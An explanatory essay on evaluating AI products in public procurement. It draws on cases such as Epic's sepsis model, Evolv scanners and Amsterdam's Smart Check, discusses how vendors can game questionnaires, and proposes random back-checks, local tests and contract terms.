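The best question would have been, "At the setting we'll use every day, how many of 100 weapons does the system catch, and how many of 100 students does it stop?" A vendor that gives the two figures separately can choose a sensitive setting for the first and a lenient one for the second. After the Utica stabbing, officials raised the sensitivity and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent, which could mean 750 searches every morning in a school of 1,500 students.

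Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, and says the FTC did not challenge the scanners' core effectiveness. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, but the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) excludes those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they would have learned during the trial what Evolv's marketing left out.

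### Pieces Technologies' error rate

Pieces, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the AI. The Texas Attorney General's Office called its accuracy claims deceptive and settled with the company in September 2024. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its figure is accurate.

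The settlement did not establish the true error rate, so the product may have been good. But the advertised figure was a poor basis for buying it, because it is unclear from the slogan what the 100,000 things are. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors. If the company instead counted individual statements, and each summary contained 20, the same rate would mean about 1,080.

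Reviewers would also need to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take one person about 12 years of full-time work. If they read 5,000 summaries and found no severe errors, they could say with the same confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,700. A vendor can check more summaries with software, but then the buyer needs to know how many errors the software misses.

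A hospital could have asked, "What counts as a severe error, how many summaries did people check, and how many severe errors did they find?" There is no public record of whether the four Texas hospitals that used the product asked anything like this. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces to either explain in its advertising what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

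### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's own staff built Smart Check, so the city had no vendor to question. The algorithm scored welfare applications to select those an investigator should examine for errors or fraud. Investigations can delay payments and involve home visits, and more than half find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how thoroughly the city prepared. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, and left out gender, nationality and age. It also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

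The city also tested for bias and found that the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Staff changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated most groups more equally.

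The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, the reverse of the original bias, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city stopped the project that November, after spending roughly €535,000.

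#### What questions had missed

An official who asked "Is it biased?" before the pilot would have got an honest and reassuring answer, because the city's own tests showed that it had fixed the bias it was most worried about. Nobody knew about the reversal until the pilot.

Some of the other problems were foreseeable. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the past cases used for training deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of applicants. It suggests that the model flagged too many people because the city had set the cut-off score too low, which would have been easy to change. Asking "How does the share of suspicious cases in your data compare with real life?" could have prompted someone to check.

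Asking "Which groups have you not tested?" would also have revealed that the city hadn't checked whether the model treated parents fairly. Lighthouse found that it wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse.

A committee of welfare recipients and advocates raised a more basic objection. It told the city in 2022 to drop the project, because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and the algorithm was a disproportionate response. The committee didn't predict how the bias would change, but following its advice would have saved the city some of the money. But after the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who were also biased against women and Dutch nationals.

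The pilot also left some uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, 22 percent, about one time in six. Lighthouse also says that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications, although according to the Pulitzer Center's account, a person also reviewed each application. The city would have learned more from a longer pilot with a clear comparison.

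### What a question can catch

A question can only bring out what somebody already knows or could work out. The problems in these cases differ in whether anyone had that knowledge when the buyer or the city had to decide:

| Problem | Who could have known beforehand? | What would have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Epic identified sepsis from billing codes | Epic | Asking how it defined a case |
| Epic's model did poorly at Michigan | Probably nobody | Testing it on the hospital's past records |
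| Evolv's scanners missed many knives | Evolv and the testing centre | Getting the full report from the centre |
| Binders and laptops set off the scanners | Schools that already had them | Telephoning one, or a trial at the school |
| Pieces' error rate was unclear | Pieces | Asking what it had counted and checked |
| Smart Check flagged too many people | The city's own staff | Comparing the training data with real applications |
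| Smart Check's bias reversed | Nobody | A trial on new applications |

Missing independent tests, undefined measures and unsuitable test data are good subjects for a question protocol. The vendor usually has the facts, and a non-technical official can often see why a bad answer matters. If the vendor lies or leaves something out, another customer or the original tester may still tell the truth.

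When nobody has the facts, someone has to test the system to get them. A test on old records is often enough, and it is much cheaper than a live trial. It would have shown a hospital how well Epic's model worked on its patients without putting any of them at risk. But Amsterdam had already got good results from testing its model on past applications, and only a test on new applications could show that those results wouldn't last.

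The Charlotte district, by contrast, asked a good question and got an honest answer, but bought the scanners anyway. A better list of questions or a longer trial would not help a district that has already decided to buy.

### Hindsight

A question that would have exposed a failure is easy to find once everyone knows what went wrong. A question that exposes only 40 percent of bad systems would still expose all three of the commercial products about 6 percent of the time by luck. Someone choosing afterwards from 20 such questions, if they were independent, would have about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one that exposes all three.

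These cases also can't show how often good systems would fail the same questions, because researchers, journalists and regulators drew attention to the systems involved for their faults. Without that rate, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio.

Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, offers a small comparison. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 patient visits at four US health systems, after each had adjusted it to its own patients. It outperformed the first version at all four:

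| Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| What AUC does Epic report? | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| How did Epic identify sepsis? | Billing codes | Clinical criteria |
| What AUC did outsiders measure? | 0.63 at Michigan in 2021; 0.65 to 0.84 in the 2026 study | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Epic's own figures barely distinguish the two versions, but they differ clearly in how they define sepsis. The question "Has anyone independent tested it at several hospitals?" would have counted against the second version, which is the better model, because nobody published such a study of it until 2026. A hospital that rejected every product without such a study would have rejected the second version for more than three years.

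Even the second version has problems that a buyer could miss by looking only at a good AUC. When the researchers set it to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. They also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30 percent of the patients with sepsis from the test. A buyer should ask how many alarms are false and which patients the test left out.

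Two versions of one product are far too few to measure a likelihood ratio. A proper comparison would match each failure with a successful product of the same kind and age. Wong and colleagues name three other sepsis models with generally better reported results: COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch. Researchers would fix the questions first. Raters would then score the answers using only documents that buyers could have obtained before the purchase, with product names removed so that the raters would not know which products had failed.

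If 80 percent of bad systems and 40 percent of good ones failed a question, researchers would need about 23 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Finding good systems with enough paperwork may be the hardest step. Journalists got the emails from Charlotte and Louisville through public-records requests, and people rarely make such requests about software that works. Researchers would have to request the same records for the successful products. Otherwise, the failures might look worse only because more is known about them.

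Amsterdam's Smart Check is best compared with other government algorithms that passed similar reviews. If most of them did well in their pilots, the reviews are probably worth having even though Smart Check passed them and still had problems, but if about half failed, passing a review is a weak reason to expect a system to work.

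## How vendors adapt to a fixed list

The questions that would have exposed Epic's and Evolv's problems are easy to write down now, and vendors can read them too. A vendor that knows what a city will ask can improve its product, or it can game the protocol by improving only its answers.

Gaming doesn't require lying. In these invented examples, most of the answers from the maker of derelict-building software could be literally true:

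| Way of gaming | Question | What the vendor does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question narrowly | "Has anyone outside your company tested it?" | Says yes, because a customer once tried it for an afternoon |
| Offering a flattering metric | "How well does it work?" | Reports 95 percent accuracy, which software that flags nothing could match |
| Reusing stock wording | "What are its limitations?" | Pastes in a paragraph that would fit any AI product |
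| Writing a policy nobody follows | "Do you have a policy for reviewing errors?" | Downloads a template that requires monthly reviews, and never holds one |
| Choosing a lenient auditor | "Has an auditor approved it?" | Hires a firm that approves nearly everyone |
| Generating answers automatically | Any of these | Has AI write the answers from company documents, and doesn't check them |

A vendor that can't find a lenient auditor can try several ordinary ones and show the city only the approval. If each of five auditors would approve a bad product 30 percent of the time, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 83 percent.

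### When a prepared answer pays

A vendor will prepare an answer when the gain from passing exceeds the cost of preparing it. Suppose the derelict-building software misses too many buildings, and passing a city's protocol would add $20,000 to the vendor's expected profit. Fixing the software would cost $150,000, while paying a consultant to test it on easy photographs would cost $5,000, so the vendor pays the consultant and doesn't fix the software.

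If 50 cities adopt the same protocol, the gain from passing rises to $1 million. The vendor could then afford to fix its product, but it could still pass by spending $5,000 on the easy test. A shared form like the GovAI FactSheet gives vendors more reason both to answer the questions and to game them.

Gaming the list can also make a product worse. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, and if the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

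A city would have this problem if it scored the software only on the share of derelict buildings it found. The vendor could lower the software's cut-off so that it flags 400 of 1,000 buildings instead of 100. The software might then find 48 of the 50 derelict ones instead of 40, which would raise its score from 80 to 96 percent. But inspectors would get 352 false alarms instead of 60.

As vendors learn a question, its likelihood ratio changes. In the earlier example, results from an outside test had a ratio of 4. Suppose bad vendors learn to commission easy tests, and 50 percent of them can now send results instead of 15 percent:

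| | Good vendors that send results | Bad vendors that send results | Ratio | Chance the product is good if the vendor sends them | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vendors adapt | 60% | 15% | 4 | 63% | 17% |
| Bad vendors adapt | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% | 26% |
| Both adapt | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 44% | 8% |

With a pass mark of 50 percent, the city should stop buying products based on these results alone. If it doesn't notice the change, about two-thirds of the products it accepts will be bad, up from just over a third.

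The last row is more encouraging. If good vendors also learn what cities want, nearly all of them will get an outside test, so a vendor without one probably has a bad product. Cities then have a better reason than before to reject a vendor that lacks a test, although having one is still a poor reason to buy.

No published study seems to have measured how quickly this happens with AI vendors.

### How a Harvard lab attacked a checklist

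Zick and colleagues examined how a vendor might get around procurement guidelines. They asked Harvard's Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab to run a red-team exercise, a deliberate attack in which the lab looked for ways to follow the text of the World Economic Forum's guidelines while defeating their purpose. According to Shen and colleagues, the guidelines came out of an initiative with more than 200 participants from government, universities and industry, and had been piloted in Britain and Brazil.

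Most of the lab's methods relied on reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a vendor could avoid explaining how its algorithm scores the severity of cancer by saying that the algorithm is too complex. An official might accept this, but developers can often build a simple model that is just as accurate, and there are ways to examine a complex one. The official could ask how much worse a simple model performed, and a vendor that never tried one will have no good answer.

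The lab also showed how a vendor could choose flattering statistics. Suppose an algorithm decides who gets a vaccine first, and the vendor lists the age, gender, race and insurance status of the patients in its training data. An official checks that the local population falls within those ranges and is satisfied. Every number on the list may be correct, but it omits how many patients had weak immune systems or worked on the front line, which could matter a great deal to who should go first.

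Other requirements are so loose that a vendor would hardly need to game them. Both the World Economic Forum's guidelines and the Canadian directive recommend monitoring a system after purchase, but neither sets a method, a measure or a schedule. A vendor could therefore promise to monitor its product and then only check once a year that it still runs.

Buyers can also avoid questions, intentionally or not. Officials told Zick and colleagues about a city that used cameras and AI to study parking in a neighbourhood with a history of heavy policing. The study covered one square, so it cost too little to trigger the full purchasing process. Another government didn't expect the welfare case management software it bought to contain AI, so it never applied its AI checks, although AI decided the order in which staff saw the cases. In some places, the agency that wants a system also supplies the facts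 that determine its risk level, and a low rating means less work for the agency.

The exercise shows that vendors could defeat some requirements, but not how often they do. Zick and colleagues don't say how many requirements the lab defeated. No vendor took part, and nobody tested whether real officials would accept the answers. The lab's members are AI researchers, so they may have thought of technical tricks that a sales team would miss, and missed some that a sales team would know. Zick and colleagues found only a few blind spots in the lists.

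### Banks that estimate their own risk

Researchers have better measurements of gaming in fields such as banking, where they can check what organisations report about themselves against other evidence. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses. Since 2007, German banks have been able to use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, if regulators approve the models. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank needs, so banks gain from low estimates much as vendors gain from high accuracy figures.

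Regulators approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so two banks might lend to the same firm in the same year and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, but only one would need more capital if its estimate were higher. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected how much capital the bank needed. If a bank whose capital was unaffected put the chance of default at 1 percent, a bank that would need more capital for a higher estimate would typically put it between 0.71 and 0.78 percent.

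The banks probably knew these loans were riskier than reported, because they charged higher interest on them. Banks that were short of capital, and so had the most to gain, also gave lower risk estimates than other banks did for the same firms. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

Banks' underestimates were worse for loans made after the rules changed, and where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs. Banks didn't suddenly lower their estimates for existing customers when regulators approved a model. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They accept that other explanations are possible, but comparing loans to the same firm rules out many of them.

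Regulators had examined these models before approving them but didn't prevent the problem. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of settings. A city official who reads one vendor's test report is much less likely to notice that a series of small choices all favoured the vendor.

### Nursing homes that rate themselves

American nursing homes get a public rating of one to five stars. Government inspectors set the starting rating, and a home can then gain or lose up to two stars based on the figures it reports on its own staffing and quality of care. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) studied 1,219 homes in California in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*. Three-star homes made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day, and five-star homes made $16.88.

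Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes that gave themselves four or five stars for quality rose from about 40 to 60 percent, while inspection ratings stayed the same. This is weak evidence that homes inflated their own ratings, because inspection ratings would have stayed flat even if every home had improved. Chief Healthcare Executive's *In reality, many of them are not really providing five-star services* explains that inspectors grade homes against each other, and only the top 10 percent in each state can get five stars.

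The researchers also found a correlation of only about 0.2 between inspection ratings and the homes' own figures. But the two self-reported ratings correlated just as weakly with each other, so the three may measure different things, since a home with plenty of nurses can still have a dirty kitchen.

Patients' complaints to the state are better evidence:

| Inspectors' rating | Overall rating after the home's own figures | Average number of complaints |
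|---|---|---|
| Three stars | Three stars | 4.6 |
| Three stars | Five stars | 4.1 |
| Five stars | Five stars | 2.4 |

Homes whose self-reported figures raised them from three stars to five had many more complaints than homes that inspectors had given five, and only slightly fewer than homes that stayed at three. Overall, the researchers found little sign that extra self-reported stars went with fewer complaints. The complaint counts aren't adjusted for size, and larger homes will tend to get more complaints.

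It is less clear how many homes cheated. In the published version of *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) identified 6 to 8.5 percent of the homes under suspicion as likely to have inflated their figures. They inferred this from ratings higher than a home's characteristics would predict, and did not observe any false reports. Many other homes may have improved.

A more recent report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), directly counted the falls that nursing homes left out of their required reports. In one year, they left out nearly 18,400 of the 42,000 such falls that put residents in hospital, according to NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025). The government publishes rates of serious falls, so a home looks better when it leaves some out. Large, for-profit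 and chain-owned homes left out the most, though some of the omissions may have been careless.

This evidence suggests that gaming is common enough to plan for, even among organisations that answer to a regulator. AI vendors have a similar motive, and usually nobody checks their answers. However, the evidence doesn't measure how many AI vendors game their answers.

### Disputed compliance reports

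The most detailed recent allegations of gaming checks in the software industry concern Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certifications. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, the data-protection certificate that some cities rely on, which an outside auditor has to issue.

In March 2026, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of faking much of this process. DeepDelver is a pseudonym for someone who claims to work for a former customer, and the post draws on leaked documents. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the accusations:

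| Subject | Allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contain the same sentence about security software | Overlap is normal, because companies adopt standard sets of safeguards |
| Conclusions | Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before customers had described their companies | Licensed auditors test the safeguards and issue the final reports |
| Evidence | Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened | Delve supplied templates, which customers were responsible for editing |
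| Auditors | The audit firms approved reports without properly checking them | The firms are independent and accredited, and customers can choose their own |

Delve's reply about wording is reasonable, because two hospitals with the same handwashing routine may describe it in the same words. Identical results are harder to explain. By DeepDelver's count, all 259 reports that covered a period of time stated that the company had made no significant changes to people's roles in that period. Even if 99 percent of companies had made none, the chance that all 259 had made none would be only about 7 percent. However, Delve's chief executive described the leaked files as drafts, and auditors could have corrected them before signing.

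The chief executive, Kaushik, later gave a fuller response in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He alleges that an attacker stole the documents and used them in a smear campaign. He also apologises to customers for the inconvenience and writes that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, had halted automation that interacted with audits, and was offering free re-audits. These steps suggest something needed fixing, but they are not an admission of fraud.

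Others' reactions don't settle the matter either. Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Development Corporate reports that one of the audit firms DeepDelver named has denied any affiliation with Delve. Around April 2026, Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had taken formal action.

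IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the Delve allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect how they protect data. An official who asked those companies "Do you have a SOC 2 report?" would have got an honest yes from all of them.

DeepDelver also writes that their own company adopted Delve's standard policies knowing they were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a week. One policy described software for controlling employees' devices, which the company didn't have. The account is anonymous and helps DeepDelver's case against Delve, but in it DeepDelver also admits to misleading customers, which people rarely invent about themselves.

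### Answers written by AI

This company used Delve's AI tool to answer security questionnaires from potential customers, and the tool answered about 70 percent of the questions. DeepDelver says that dozens of the answers were false. Kaushik cites the same 70 percent as evidence that the AI works. Both could be right, because the tool took its answers from the company's policies, and an AI model can accurately summarise a false policy.

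False answers are harder to spot when a vendor uses AI to write every answer from one set of policies, because the answers will agree with each other and with the policies. Employees who improvise may contradict each other, and an official who compares their answers can notice.

Vendors can also prepare answers much faster with AI. At ten minutes a question, a 200-question form takes an employee about 33 hours. If AI answers 140 of the questions and nobody checks its answers, the employee needs only ten hours. Current AI models could probably draft nearly all of the answers, and write them better than most sales teams would.

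Honest vendors benefit too, because a tiny company with a good product can now fill out a long form in an afternoon. But a complete, well-written form will be weaker evidence that the vendor took care over it.

Nobody seems to have measured how many vendors use AI to answer officials' questions, or whether its answers are less accurate than those of employees. The AI's answers might be more accurate if the company's documents are good, since a salesperson who doesn't know the answer may guess.

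### When the cheapest way to pass is to do the work

According to DeepDelver, some customers ticked a box without ever looking at the company's SOC 2 report. Others asked for its latest risk assessment and its penetration test report. In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into a company's systems, but the company had only run a cheaper automatic scan. It lost several sales, then hurried to do the security work properly with an outside adviser and saved a few other sales.

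This is one anonymous account, but it shows how a list can improve the companies that answer it. Once customers wanted to see the evidence, better wording didn't help, and the company had to do some of the work it had claimed to have done.

Officials can judge a question by working out the cheapest way to pass it:

| Question | Cheapest way to pass | Would this improve the product? |
|---|---|---|
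| "Do you have a policy on errors?" | Download one | No |
| "How accurate is it in your tests?" | Test it on easy photographs | No |
| "Has an outside expert tested it?" | Hire a lenient expert | Probably not |
| "Can we see the errors you found last month and what you changed?" | Look for errors and fix a few, or forge the records | Somewhat, if forgery is risky |
| "Can we telephone any of your customers?" | Keep customers happy | Often, though they may not know what the software misses |
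| "How many buildings does it miss and wrongly flag in photographs we took last week?" | Make software that works on them | Yes |

Once a city asks the last question, the $5,000 test on easy photographs no longer helps the vendor, because the vendor hasn't seen the city's photographs. If only one city asks it, the vendor won't spend $150,000 on better software to gain $20,000, so it will probably not bid, which also protects the city. If 50 cities ask it, the vendor would gain $1 million, more than enough to pay for the improvement.

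Requiring records that are hard to fake can have a similar effect. After 2014, the US government began adding payroll information to nursing homes' staffing reports. A home whose figures must match its payroll can't overstate its staffing as easily, so it has more reason to earn a star by hiring nurses. Han and colleagues considered even the revised system open to manipulation because it still relied heavily on what homes reported.

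Even when vendors can do well on a question only by improving their software, they will improve only what the question tests. If every city takes its test photographs in summer, vendors will have little reason to make software that can recognise a derelict building in the snow.

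## Building a short protocol that works when vendors know it

A city can't keep its questions secret for long, so a protocol has to work on vendors that have read it. The best experiment on getting honest reports from people with a reason to mislead comes from pollution control in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

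Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
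- Auditors got a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings by visiting plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring again.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but back-checks found that 59 percent were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

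Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports this as a 28 percent drop in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator usually threatened to close plants or cut off their power only when their pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

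Because the researchers introduced the four parts as a package, they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the money helped. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work, even with back-checks.

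The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the trial compared a sensible system with an obviously bad one. The objection is fair, but the bad system is the usual one for AI. Employers choose and pay their own auditors under New York City's hiring law, as companies do for SOC 2 reports.

Cities could copy the Gujarat system by having each vendor pay a fixed fee to a body such as the GovAI Coalition, which would assign a tester at random and repeat some of the tests. Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in 2015, according to J-PAL. AI test results may be harder to check than pollution readings, because two testers can disagree about what counts as an error. They would need to test the same version on the same cases and agree beforehand on the right answers.

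### Checking a few answers at random

A city can back-check a vendor's answers itself, by telephoning a customer or getting a test report directly from the tester. As with insurers, lying doesn't pay if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from lying

The penalty includes the profit the vendor loses if the city cancels the sale. Suppose a false answer would earn the maker of the derelict-building software $20,000, and getting caught would cost it that profit plus $80,000 in damages. The total penalty is $100,000, so the chance of detection must exceed 20 percent to deter the lie. If a check exposes only 80 percent of false answers, the city has to check more than a quarter of all answers, and two out of seven would be enough.

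If the city only cancels the sale when it catches a lie, a vendor that would have lost the sale by telling the truth risks nothing by lying, and it can expect to gain at any chance of detection below 100 percent. Damages deter such a vendor because they leave it worse off if caught than if it had told the truth.

Vendors that lie more are easier to catch. If three of seven answers are false, a random check of two will include at least one of them 71 percent of the time.

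This arithmetic assumes that vendors weigh the odds and that the city can collect damages. A start-up about to run out of money may take the risk anyway and be unable to pay. Holding back part of the price until the checks are finished is safer than suing later.

### Drawing questions at random

A city could also publish 40 questions and draw five at random after vendors have submitted their bids. A vendor that has prepared for 20 of the 40 will be ready for all five only 2.4 percent of the time:

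20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 = 0.024

The protection weakens quickly as vendors prepare more. A vendor ready for 30 questions has a 22 percent chance of being ready for all five it is asked, and one ready for 35 has a 49 percent chance. The protection also depends on the city requiring good answers to all five. If three are enough, a vendor that prepared for only half the list will pass half the time.

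Choosing written questions at random probably achieves little now that AI can draft 40 answers in an afternoon. Random selection is more useful for requesting evidence that takes longer to create than the vendor has to reply. For example, the city could pick one of the past 12 months at random and ask for that month's error log within three days. A vendor that never kept logs would have only those three days to forge one.

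A draw can also leave out the most important question, so the city should always ask how many derelict buildings the software misses, and use the draw to decide which supporting evidence to request.

### Testing on the official's own cases

A local test is the hardest of these defences to game, because a vendor can't rehearse for cases it hasn't seen. *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026), a cheat sheet from the Open Contracting Partnership, which advises governments on purchasing, recommends a paid pilot before full deployment.

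Suppose an official runs a product on 100 of the office's own cases, for which the right answers are known, and rejects it if it makes ten or more errors:

| True accuracy of the product | Chance that the official rejects it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 85% | 94% |
| 80% | More than 99% |

If good products are 95 percent accurate and bad ones 85 percent, a good product is about 18 times as likely to pass the test as a bad one. A pass would therefore raise a product's chance of being good from 30 to 88 percent. But the official can't learn much from the test about a product that is 90 percent accurate. Telling 90 from 95 percent with about a 5 percent chance of error each way would take roughly 300 cases.

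These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The official chose the cases individually and at random from those the product will handle. A hundred houses on one street might share a feature that the software handles unusually well.
- The vendor has not seen the cases.
- The official's answers are right. If 5 percent of them are wrong, a product that is 95 percent accurate will appear to make nine or ten errors, and will fail about half the time.
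- All errors matter equally. They often don't, and software that flags no buildings at all would pass this test 97 percent of the time if only 5 percent of buildings are derelict. The city should test 100 derelict buildings and 100 sound ones, and set a limit for each.

Testing many bad products also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If ten products that are each 85 percent accurate take the test, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one passes. It is better to narrow the field with questions first, then retest the winner on new cases.

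### Turning answers into contract terms

A vendor can write "95 percent accurate" on a form but decline to guarantee that accuracy in the contract. Vorys' *Key Contract Terms and Conditions for AI Products and Services*, a law firm's guide, notes that providers may broadly disclaim any warranty that their results are accurate.

The standard addendum in the DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) closes this gap for Washington, DC. The vendor attests that its completed factsheet "accurately represents the AI system", and must update it every year and within 30 days of any substantive change. Violating the addendum is a material breach of contract, and its terms override conflicting licence terms. The vendor must also give the city a way to monitor the system's accuracy.

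The federal government has considered something similar. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) describes a clause, proposed in March, that would set performance standards and override vendors' terms on AI. The General Services Administration proposed a revised version in June, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

Most existing contracts contain few provisions on these matters. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. About 5 percent concerned transparency, including the right to audit a system, and 2.4 percent concerned fairness and accountability.

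If a warranty rests on a factsheet that promises "high accuracy", a city will struggle to prove a breach because the promise is too imprecise. The city could instead write the local test into the contract. In a City and County of San Francisco contract (2026), the test would fit under "Acceptance Tests", defined as the procedures and standards that a system must meet before the city accepts it.

A city could also repeat the test every three months and demand a refund if the software misses ten or more of 100 derelict buildings. But software that finds 95 percent of derelict buildings would still fail at least one of 12 tests about 29 percent of the time by chance, so an honest vendor might refuse the clause or raise its price.

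The city can fix this by requiring a second test, on new buildings, before any refund. The good software would then have less than a 1 percent chance of ever failing both tests in the same quarter over three years. Software that finds only 85 percent would have an 89 percent chance of failing both in any one quarter.

The contract should also name the version the city tested and allow a new test after each major update. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* recommends including a procedure for returning to an earlier version, which the city will want if an update makes the product worse.

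Not every buyer can get such terms. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025), which offers sample clauses to lawyers buying AI, advises those who can't negotiate to consider how much risk they will tolerate. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even the strictest contract doesn't guarantee protection.

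Small cities may do better by joining a contract that a larger government has negotiated. Kim and Kesari analysed a national dataset in which more than four in five state AI contracts came through a shared purchasing programme. Because dozens of governments could use the same contract, including or omitting a protective clause could affect all of them.

### When to call an expert

Before they read any answers, officials should decide what will make them call an expert. Otherwise, an official who doesn't understand an answer may be too embarrassed to say so, or may not notice the problem.

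The system's purpose is a good place to start. San José's privacy office approves low-risk purchases quickly and sends high-risk ones for a fuller review, as Kim and Kesari describe. Canada's federal government uses a 65-question assessment to give each automated decision system an impact level, which determines the safeguards it needs, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *What to Ask Before You Buy*.

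An answer can also reveal that a seemingly simple purchase needs an expert. A city might call one if any of these is true:

- The system affects someone's income, liberty, health or safety.
- The vendor can't express its product's performance as a number of errors out of a number of cases.
- The system predicts something different from what the office wants to know, such as how much care people use instead of how much they need.
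- The product makes between 7 and 12 errors in a local test of 100 cases.

The last rule would send an expert about a quarter of each group of products, those that are 95 percent accurate and those that are 85 percent accurate. The official could accept products with fewer errors than the referred ones and reject products with more, and would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time at either accuracy level. The expert could then run more cases on the referred products.

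An expert doesn't have to be a machine learning specialist. Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* divides its long list of questions among procurement staff, the department that will use the system, and IT or data staff. For a benefits system, an experienced caseworker may be the best person to judge whether the software is predicting the right thing.

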